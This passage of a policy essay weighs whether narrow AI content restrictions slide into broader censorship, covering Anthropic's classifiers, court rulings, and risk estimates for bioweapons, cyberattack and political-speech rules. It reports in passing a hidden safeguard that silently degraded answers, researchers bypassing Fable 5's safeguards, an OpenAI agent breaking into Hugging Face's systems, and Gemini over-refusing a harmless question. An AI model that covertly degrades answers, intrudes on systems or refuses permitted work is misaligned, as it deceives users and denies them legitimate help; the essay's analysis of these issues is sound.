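Verified users can avoid some of these restrictions. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several of its models with looser biology safeguards. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* mentions a similar program for security researchers, the Cyber Verification Program, and lists complaints about the blocks. Such programs help the people the rule hurts most, but only if they belong to an institution or profession that Anthropic recognises, so amateurs still get the weaker model.

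The Chinese company Moonshot chose a more permanent method in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so it can't rely on a classifier that users could leave out. But if Moonshot has cut too much, it can't fix the mistake in a few weeks, as Anthropic did with its classifier.

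### Have these tools reached opinions?

Anthropic's classifiers have spread to subjects unrelated to weapons. Its help pages list classifiers for "distillation", which means training a rival model on Claude's answers, and for the development of frontier language models. Both use the same rerouting that Fable 5 uses for biology. If either classifier stops a request before Claude has answered, the customer still pays. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

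LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that Fable 5 at first silently gave worse answers to users who appeared to be building a competing model. After protests in June, Anthropic apologised and moved these requests into the visible system, where users learn that they have been switched to a weaker model. According to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the developers warned that a visible safeguard is easier to work around, so keeping it robust would mean more false positives for a while.

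This looks like a modest case of slippage. The rerouting system already existed for biology and hacking, so sending another subject through it took Anthropic little effort. But Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to stop distillation anyway, and it first built its safeguard against rival developers separately from the visible system. The expansion protected the company's own interests, and none of the categories on Anthropic's list concerns a political or moral opinion. There is also no clear evidence that another large American company has used a weapons classifier to restrict opinions. Claude's refusals of contentious speech probably come from its general training, which predates these classifiers.

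The hidden safeguard is still the most worrying precedent for restrictions on opinions, because counting refusals would have missed it. If a company quietly gave weaker arguments to people on one side of a political question, SpeechMap's judge would probably mark the answers complete. To find the difference, researchers would need to send paired requests from both sides and have a judge compare the quality of the replies.

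## What keeps a narrow restriction narrow?

A narrow restriction that most voters think is good can still fail if enough of them expect it to lead to a broad one. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. In his example, a proposal for limited cameras gets only 42% of the vote if the 14% of voters who want limited cameras expect it to lead to full surveillance and vote no.

Suppose the constitution forbids the police to archive the tapes or use face recognition. The 14% who feared B can then safely vote for A, which passes with 56% and does not lead to B. Volokh concludes that firm rights against B can make A easier to enact, provided the people who fear B trust the courts. He cites the US Constitution, whose supporters offered checks and balances, and eventually a Bill of Rights, to people who feared that even a small federal government would grow. The federal government grew a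 great deal anyway, but Volokh thinks the Constitution probably slowed its growth.

Rights can widen as well as restrictions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* warns that a court ruling in favour of gun ownership might first reassure people enough to pass a modest gun law, then change opinion so much that judges or voters undo that law. Similarly, a strong right to receive AI output could calm fears about a weapons rule and later give a court grounds to strike the rule down.

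### American courts and online speech

A constitutional bar on B works against every slippery-slope mechanism, because legislators' reasons for wanting B don't matter if the courts won't allow it. But the First Amendment binds only governments, so a company can still restrict its own chatbot as broadly as it likes.

In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down parts of the Communications Decency Act, which had made it a crime to send minors "indecent" material online. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that the Court applied strict scrutiny because the law also burdened adults. Congress then wrote a narrower law, limited to commercial posts "harmful to minors", but in 2004 the Court held that it was probably unconstitutional too, since filtering software could protect children while restricting adults'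 speech less.

The Court was more lenient in 2025, when it upheld Texas's age checks for commercial sites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. It used intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that a law not be substantially broader than necessary to serve an important interest. The three dissenting justices thought the Texas law might well have passed strict scrutiny, and objected mainly to the easier test. That test could matter a good deal for AI because, according to the Congressional Research Service, a broad reading of the decision might let courts apply it to any law aimed at unprotected speech, such as fraud or defamation, even if the law also burdens lawful speech.

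Legislatures have already extended restrictions well beyond pornography, and courts have blocked only some of the new laws. In February 2026 a judge blocked Virginia's one-hour default limit on social media for under-16s, less than two months after it took effect (Kalau 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). But in July the Supreme Court let Texas require parents' permission for most app downloads while lawsuits continue (Totenberg and Martin 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*). A month later a judge refused to block California's limits on personalised feeds for minors, reasoning that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not speech (Stanciuc 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

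In a post in Techdirt's *age estimation* collection, Molly Buckley of EFF argues that age checks have spread as her organisation predicted when legislators said they would apply only to adult sites. In June 2026, an appeals court upheld Ohio's law requiring parental consent for children's social media accounts. Masnick, in Techdirt's *netchoice* collection, traces that ruling to the 2025 decision on Texas. But the Ohio judges applied strict scrutiny, so the easier test from the Texas decision can't explain the result. They found the evidence that social media harms children stronger than the evidence about violent video games that the Supreme Court had rejected in 2011. Masnick replies that the Surgeon General's report they relied on admits it has no proof of cause. If he is right, a constitutional check can weaken without any change in the legal test, because judges may share the public's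 alarm.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

American courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the first case, in which a judge was "not prepared" to hold at an early stage that a language model's output is speech. The case concerned a teenager who killed himself after talking to a chatbot made by Character.AI. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* reports that the judge did let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, the right that Sunstein stresses. The parties settled before the court decided the main question. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that it has come up again in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, where the widow of a man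 killed there is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

If chatbot output is not speech, the First Amendment, the strongest American check on state censorship, may not apply to it. EFF argues that the government could then ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Full protection would still leave room for some narrow rules. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) points out that defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity would remain unprotected whoever or whatever produced them. Instructions for making a nerve agent are not in any of these categories, so a law against them might have to pass strict scrutiny, but preventing mass killing is about as strong an interest as a government can have. A ruling that protects chatbot output would therefore probably allow a careful weapons law but block a ban on political answers, which should make A easier to accept.

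### Definitions and reasons

A rule is harder to stretch case by case when its definition is tied to a concrete danger, whether the pressure comes from officials, tired reviewers or the effort of drawing lines. California's SB 53, for example, sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Masnick thinks "nudification" apps deserve shunning, but argues in Techdirt's *strict scrutiny* collection that legislators drafted Minnesota's 2026 ban on the technology far too broadly. xAI sued in July, and a judge ruled against it in September. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises the judge for holding xAI's delay of almost three months against the company. So even where a court could correct a loose definition, it may not do so quickly.

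Someone also has to hold officials to a definition. Citron reports that in June 2016 the EU's justice commissioner answered human rights groups' worries about the term "hate speech" by pointing to existing EU law and court rulings. By that December she was complaining that the companies had left up fake news. Citron advises companies to hold officials to the sources they cite.

Stating the reason for a narrow rule is meant to stop people from drawing a broader lesson from it. One discouraging example is that one of the Supreme Court's reasons for allowing the police to collect phone numbers had largely dropped out of the debate by 2001. A chatbot could do better than a court opinion by repeating the reason whenever it refuses. If it said that it won't help with a pathogen because the answer could help someone cause mass deaths, users would at least know the company's principle, and could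 object if the company also refused to help with a pamphlet.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date means that a restriction's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to win the next vote. In Volokh's marijuana example, the harsh ban passes with 60% and then stays in place because any change needs 55% and only 50% would vote for repeal. If the ban expired after five years, its supporters would need 55% to renew it, but only 50% of voters prefer it to legal sale. It would lapse, though 60% would still vote for the mild ban and restart the process.

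An expiry date does much less to stop cost-lowering slippery slopes. Once the government has paid for the cameras, 60% of voters prefer full surveillance to none, so they would renew it. Something similar happened with the EU's temporary permission to scan messages. Providers already had the systems when the permission lapsed, and legislators restored it within three months. The expiry date did force them to vote again, whereas Google's "temporary" limits on election questions had no fixed end.

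### Tools that do only one job

The most direct way to prevent cost-lowering is to build a tool that can't do B, like Volokh's incompatible cameras. Hash matching offers only weak protection of this kind because any file can be added to the list. Apple's engineers couldn't find a safeguard they were willing to rely on.

A classifier trained only on pathogens is harder to reuse than a general "harm" classifier that scores every request. The system around the classifier is easier to reuse. Anthropic, for example, sent requests it suspected of distillation through the rerouting it had built for biology and hacking. A determined government can also pay for a second system, as the internet provider Sky did for copyright blocking.

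### Citron's four safeguards

Citron doubted that legislators would pass laws against censorship creep, and thought technology companies might be the best protection against it. Her four safeguards are meant to stop governments from using companies' rules to silence critics. She does not oppose moderation itself. In a later article with Jonathon Penney, excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy, she calls it a myth that free expression always loses when companies remove posts.

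The first thing that keeps a restriction narrow is a clear definition, which companies should publish with specific examples. OpenAI comes closest among AI companies, because its Model Spec works through sample requests and explains which rules users can change. Publishing rules makes it harder to widen them gradually without anyone noticing, as Mowshowitz's comparison of the old and new versions showed. But a published policy may leave something out, as Anthropic's did with its hidden safeguard against rival developers.

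The second is accountability. Citron wants officials to identify themselves and use a separate channel when requesting removals. She wants moderators to presume against removal, give written reasons, and send any decision to remove through a second review. The person who posted the material should be notified of its removal and be able to appeal. For shared lists of banned files, she favours either a flat rule against government contributions or several layers of review. None of the large AI companies appears to have published an equivalent procedure for officials who want a model's answers changed. People knew that Missouri's attorney general had threatened OpenAI over its ranking of presidents because he made the threat publicly.

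The third safeguard is transparency about government requests, including informal ones. Twitter reported that in the second half of 2016 governments sent it 716 requests about the terrorism rules in its terms of service, covering 5,929 accounts, and that 85 per cent led to removal. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on government requests for users' data, but those figures don't cover requests to change what a chatbot says. Pressure to change a chatbot is also harder to count than requests to delete posts, because an official can ask for a change in training or tone without naming a particular answer.

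Companies publish some refusal figures, such as Anthropic's 3 per cent on paired political requests, but each chooses its own questions, so outside counts are more useful. xAI rewrote Grok 4 Fast's system prompt after SpeechMap's results, which is the clearest case of a company reversing a restriction because of a published figure. However, xAI had more reason than most to respond because it sells Grok as unusually open.

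The fourth is an ombudsman, someone with experience of journalism who would examine government requests and all additions to shared lists. No large AI company seems to have one for its model's answers. Meta's Oversight Board comes closest, and Facebook exempted satire after the Board reversed a removal. The Board also studied ten chatbots, but its findings did not bind the companies that made them. Outside review is most valuable where staff get little feedback, since a reviewer who tells them which refusals were wrong could stop their standards from drifting. But independent review can also extend a restriction, as when a judge ordered BT to use its child abuse filter against pirated films.

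All four depend on the companies' goodwill, and a company can drop them as quickly as it adopts them. Meta rewrote its hate speech rules in a day. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* discusses the same problem with political deals between interest groups, which a later legislature can overturn. A public promise still has some value, because breaking it attracts press coverage and SB 53 makes some promises enforceable.

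### Competition and downloadable models

Some restrictions spread because it is expensive to sort restricted requests from permitted ones. Competition works against this, since a company whose users can switch to another chatbot has a reason to sort more carefully. But users have to notice a refusal before they can react to it, so few will leave over an argument the chatbot omitted without telling them.

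Users also need another service to switch to. Citron notes that people could get around censorship on the early internet because material blocked on one site could reappear on another with about as many readers, which is no longer true when a few platforms hold most of the audience. Competition among chatbots is also a poor check on restrictions if the main companies face the same pressure and tighten together. Meta and OpenAI both imposed stricter settings on teenagers within about a year while facing lawsuits over young users, so a 16-year-old would have gained little by switching between them.

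Models with downloadable weights are a better safeguard, because neither their developer nor a government can recall the copies people already have. These models can still come with censorship. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, was among the models that refused to criticize repressive governments more often than free ones. But a skilled user can retrain such a model, which isn't possible with the hidden parts of a commercial service. Most people will never do this, so downloadable models protect determined dissidents better than they protect ordinary users who don't know what the model withholds.

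Downloadable models let people escape overly broad restrictions, but they also let people escape limits on dangerous content. Suppose a narrow restriction, A, has a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 16 from the chance that it leads to a broader restriction, B. A should be rejected. If downloadable models halve the harm of B, A's expected harm falls to 8. A is then worth adopting if its benefit falls only to 9, but not if it falls to 6 because would-be poisoners can escape A too. Evasion may also lead legislators to restrict the weights themselves, which would remove this check on B.

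Removing dangerous material before training, as Moonshot did with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, could reduce the danger without affecting political argument. So far the gain looks modest. The model's score on the hacking test fell by less than ten points, and a user with the right data could try to train the missing skills back in.

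## How strong is the warning for particular AI restrictions?

The table below applies the decision rule to five AI restrictions. For each restriction A, B is the broader restriction that seems most likely to follow, which isn't always the one critics mention. The table rates how much adopting A raises the chance of B over the next ten years in the United States and Europe. "Low" means less than 5 percentage points, "moderate" means 5 to 20, and "high" means more than 20. These ratings are the author's judgments, since nobody has measured the risks.

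| Restriction (A) | Most plausible B | Mechanisms | Checks | Nearest case | Benefit of A | Harm of B | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing help with biological weapons | Lasting limits on lawful biology | Costly line-drawing, trust in expert rules | Concrete definition, verified access, complaints from biologists | Anthropic's near-total biology block, mostly lifted in two months | Large if AI really helps novices | Moderate | Low |
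| Limiting help with cyberattacks | Government control over who may use or publish capable models | Evasion, company limits that become law | Courts, industry opposition | The June 2026 export order on Fable 5 | Fairly large, but shrinks as rivals catch up | Large | Moderate |
| Banning sexual images of real people | Removal of lawful nudity and satire | Costly line-drawing, demands for equal protection | Consent as the test, First Amendment | Britain's intimate-image laws since 2015 | Large | Moderate | Low |
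| Limiting chatbots for minors by age checks | Adults must prove their age or accept teenagers' rules | Cost-lowering | Courts, in part | Age checks on pornography and social media | Uncertain, possibly large | Moderate | Moderate |
| Restricting false or hateful political content | Suppression of lawful opinion | Demands for equal protection, shifting standards, official pressure | First Amendment (against governments only), competition | Platforms' hate speech rules, 2014–2023 | Uncertain, probably small | Very large | High |

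### Biological weapons

The benefit of refusing this help depends on how much AI would otherwise help an amateur. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models lone attackers trying to start an epidemic, estimating how many people could make a suitable virus, how many would try, how often an attack would take off and how many people would die. If AI enabled another 10 per cent of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan the attack, the number of capable people would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase that Righetti values at about $100 billion. The 1.0 per cent is extremely uncertain and could be anything from 0.15 to 13 per cent. The median estimate from eleven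 reviewers was lower, with expected deaths rising to 8,000 a year.

The best direct test, a randomised trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found no such help. Novices attempted laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the three core tasks in eight weeks, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it. After seeing the result, they lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that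 AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

That later trial might well find a larger effect, because the first one used models from the summer of 2025 and Anthropic says that Fable 5 now outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems as novices with only the internet. Both results can be right, because bench work takes practical skill that such problems don't test.

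Experts also think that precautions would work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, or 1.25 per cent if AI let half of non-experts make influenza. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent, which removes almost nine-tenths of the increase. The forecast covers both measures together, so refusals alone would account for only part of the reduction.

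The added risk of lasting limits on lawful biology looks low. Anthropic lifted most of its block on biology questions within two months. Biologists notice refusals and can explain why a refusal is wrong, and the company wants them as customers. The risk would rise to moderate if a legislature heavily punished harmful answers but did not punish needless refusals. Restrictions on weapons information are much less likely to spread to political opinion, and the best reason to revise that estimate would be proof that a weapons classifier had been used against opinions.

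### The biological case in numbers

Righetti estimates that unrestricted AI help could add $100 billion a year in losses. At the same value per death, the reviewers' figures imply about $50 billion. If the laboratory trial is closer to the truth, the added loss might be $5 billion. That last figure and all those that follow are this author's guesses.

Suppose refusals prevent a fifth of the loss, because DNA screening already stops some attacks and attackers can turn to open-weight models. A is then worth $20 billion, $10 billion or $1 billion a year, not counting the cost of blocked research. Suppose also that lasting limits on lawful biology would cost $20 billion a year, and broad political censorship of AI $1 trillion, roughly 3 per cent of American output.

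| | Lower guess | Middle guess | Upper guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk of limits on lawful biology | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Added risk of political censorship | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Expected yearly harm from both | $0.7 billion | $2.6 billion | $12 billion |

On the lower guess, A is worth adopting at all three benefit levels. On the middle guess, it is worth adopting if the benefit is $20 billion or $10 billion, but not if it is $1 billion. On the upper guess, it is worth adopting only if the benefit is $20 billion.

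The harm of B matters as much. With the middle guesses for added risk, raising the harm of censorship to $5 trillion a year increases the expected harm to $10.6 billion, so a restriction worth $10 billion is no longer worth adopting. Lowering the harm of censorship to $200 billion a year reduces the expected harm to $1 billion, at which point the least valuable version of A would break even.

In the middle column, political censorship accounts for $2 billion of the $2.6 billion, although it is only one-fifteenth as likely as limits on biology. A critic therefore has most to gain by showing that the 0.2 per cent probability is too low. Even with no slope, A would do more harm than good if it were worth only $1 billion and blocking legitimate research cost more than that.

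### Cyberattacks

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate the benefit of limiting one kind of hacking help. A worm spreads from computer to computer by itself, and the worst so far, NotPetya, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017. The hard part of building one is finding a flaw that lets it take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to do that within three months, expected damage would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The roughly 20 experts and forecasters they surveyed thought that refusals and other safeguards would reduce the risk, mainly by stopping less skilled attackers, but disagreed a good deal about how much.

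The worst fears have not come true so far. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether an AI-enabled attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country by July 2026. Their final estimate was 4 per cent, and no such attack happened.

The benefit of restricting one model also shrinks as rival models improve. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, its best model for hacking, only to selected organisations. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that by the end of that month the UK AI Security Institute had found another developer's model about as good. That model scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level tasks, and Mythos scored 68.6 per cent. Limits on one model still gain time, but less than the policy debate assumes.

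Limits on hacking help also hinder defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that overly broad restrictions could weaken national security by slowing the spread of defensive tools. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's staff tried to investigate the breach with Anthropic's Opus. The model refused, so they used an open-weight model instead.

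*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) expresses this trade-off mathematically for models whose safeguards users can remove. Other things being equal, the safeguards are worth having if the harm they prevent by deterring casual misuse is greater than the value defenders lose by working more slowly. Suppose casual misuse would do 100 units of harm and the safeguards deter 30 per cent of it, preventing 30 units. If defenders get 400 units of value from the model and the safeguards take away 10 per cent of that, defenders lose 40 units, and the model is better without the safeguards. Verified access can reduce that loss. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which has checked the identities of thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams so that they can use more permissive tools.

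The broader restriction to fear here is government control over who may use or publish a capable model. This happened briefly in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or the less restricted Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic later found that much weaker models could identify the same flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

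The order closely resembles Volokh's enforcement mechanism, in which people evade a narrow limit and the authorities respond with a broader one. But the limit probably didn't cause the order, because the government would have had more reason to step in if Anthropic had released the model with no limit on hacking help. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a stricter classifier.

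Some results of the episode could make the next intervention easier. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and to their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the commerce secretary said the work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean much more than blocking hackers. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's users must let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, so officials could ask for those records.

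Companies' own limits could also turn into law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, reports that Anthropic called for this power two days before the government suspended its models. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters thought Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos brought such a restriction closer because it showed that models had become dangerous, which matches the snowball effect in the smoking study. Others thought companies' restraint made state action less necessary, which matches that study's pressure-valve effect.

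The author rates the added risk as moderate, although much of the chance of state control would exist even without company limits. If the government suspended a comparable model that had no hacking filter, the rating should fall, because filters would look irrelevant. If the government used the same power over a model's political answers, the rating should rise to high.

### Images, age checks and political claims

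A ban on sexual images of real people has an obvious benefit, as the Grok scandal showed, and people seldom need such images to make a lawful point. The main danger is that platforms will delete lawful nudity and satire in their rush to meet deadlines like the one in the Take It Down Act. Public figures may also ask for protection against other unflattering fakes, as Martin Luther King's estate did with OpenAI's videos. But whether someone consented is usually a factual question rather than a political one, and Britain's law expanded for ten years without covering political speech. The added risk is low, but it would become moderate if a regulator or court applied one of these laws to a non-sexual picture of a politician.

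The benefit of limiting chatbots for minors is harder to measure. Neither the lawsuits over users' deaths nor the tests of existing protections show how much harm a working rule would prevent. Adults may end up having to prove their age to use an ordinary chatbot, as some already do because of OpenAI's age prediction. The author estimates the chance of compulsory checks for most adults at about 60 per cent with rules for minors and 45 per cent without them, since parents and legislators are pressing for checks anyway. The rules therefore add 15 points of risk, which is moderate even though the checks themselves are likely. The added risk would look lower if several countries required checks for adults without first having rules for minors, and high if a legislature extended the checks from sexual material to news or politics.

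Restrictions on false or hateful political content have the weakest evidence of benefit and could lead to the most dangerous outcome, the suppression of lawful opinion. That would also silence people who might otherwise get the restriction lifted. The EU's ban on Russian state outlets reduced pro-Russian tweets, but that doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Censorship envy, reviewers' drifting standards and official pressure could all widen such a rule.

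Two critics add a little evidence. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that people from "counter-disinformation" work are moving into AI safety and bringing its habits with them. The group campaigns against online censorship, and its examples include a researcher who had once called for special measures against Donald Trump. People can carry standards from one job to another, but a few careers don't show how any AI company's rules will change. Isackson's *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes Gemini refusing a harmless question about a Russian journalist's remarks on unrest in Paris after a match. That is over-refusal, but one example can't show whether it is getting worse.

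The author rates the added risk here as high, but with less confidence than in the other four cases. Most large platforms did widen their hate speech rules, but some began with broad ones and several later loosened their rules on political speech, so B can happen without a narrow first rule and might not last. The rating applies to rules about which claims are false or hateful, and it would be lower for a viewpoint-neutral rule such as OpenAI's ban on targeted persuasion. If narrow rules on falsehood survived a change of government in each direction, that would be good evidence that the rating is too high.

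### When lifting a restriction is the first step

The same reasoning applies to removing restrictions. Let 0 be the current limit, A a modest loosening and B a much more dangerous one.

Social media provides a real example of a slope toward looser rules. X let users write notes on misleading posts and relied on them increasingly as it loosened its other rules. When Meta dropped its American fact-checkers, it said its replacement would resemble X's system, and it later built the first version with code that X had published. X had therefore set a precedent for Meta's step and made it easier. But Meta also had political reasons to drop the fact-checkers and might have done it anyway, so this slope is about as uncertain as most slopes toward stricter rules.

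Anthropic's looser biology filter could lead to further loosening. The company has already rewritten the rules and produced new training examples, so the next exemption should take less work. If no attack follows, people may conclude that the rest of the filter is unnecessary, although attacks might be rare with or without it. But Anthropic says it will open professional research through trusted access, so it would still vet who gets the more dangerous help. A promised loosening may also never happen, as when OpenAI abandoned its adult mode.

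Governments can push companies to loosen AI restrictions as well as to tighten them. Bove reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. If Anthropic had given in, other companies would have found it harder to keep similar restrictions. In late August 2026, a federal judge ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) uses the case to warn about officials who make flimsy national security allegations against businesses. Londono argues that the power to punish AI companies needs clearer limits. Such limits would help against government pressure in either direction.

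A company can narrow an overly broad rule, but nobody can recall published model weights. In one illustration from *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, releasing a model adds about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders, because defenders find substitutes faster. According to the paper, defenders can gain more than attackers if the model is much more useful to them. Publishing the weights of a model that can help with weapons therefore needs a more careful estimate of its effects than loosening a filter on a company's own servers.

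### Precaution on both sides

Some people would say, without doing the arithmetic, that a small chance of disaster is reason enough to act. Anthropic reasoned partly this way when it blocked nearly all biology questions, because misuse could be catastrophic. Others apply the same reasoning to AI as a whole. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly that the company's product had a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction within a decade.

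The article argues that people who want to prevent extinction would cause a different disaster by leaving the technology to an unaccountable monopoly, "enforced through tyrannical means", and depriving the public of tools for defending itself. In the post *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, the free-speech lawyer Byrne (2026) rejects both the prediction of extinction and the claim that total state control is the right response, for lack of evidence. Byrne adds that one could just as easily argue for forcing Anthropic to publish its models.

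The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts on both fears, asking what would happen if AI advanced rapidly. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. On the second question, some forecasters cited AI's usefulness for surveillance and censorship. Neither figure measures how much a content restriction would raise or lower these risks.

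Suppose a restriction cuts the yearly chance of a terrible epidemic from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent but raises the yearly chance of lasting censorship from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. A rule against increasing the chance of any disaster forbids both adopting the restriction, which makes censorship more likely, and going without it, which leaves a higher risk of an epidemic. To choose, people have to compare the sizes of the two changes and the harm of each disaster, which is the calculation the rule was supposed to replace.

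Precaution has another weakness as a reason for A. If any small chance of catastrophe justifies blocking a pathogen question, it can also justify blocking most of chemistry, and perhaps any argument that might radicalise someone. A company that defends a narrow rule this way makes the broader rule easier to defend. Opponents can hold a company to a concrete threshold like the one in California's SB 53.

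Some measures reduce the risk of an epidemic without adding to the risk of censorship. Laws that make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, restrict who can buy the material but leave everyone free to ask questions about biology. The forecast that safeguards and screening together would bring epidemic risk almost back to its baseline doesn't separate their effects. If screening accounts for most of the reduction, AI refusals add less protection, and a smaller added risk of censorship would be enough to outweigh their benefit.
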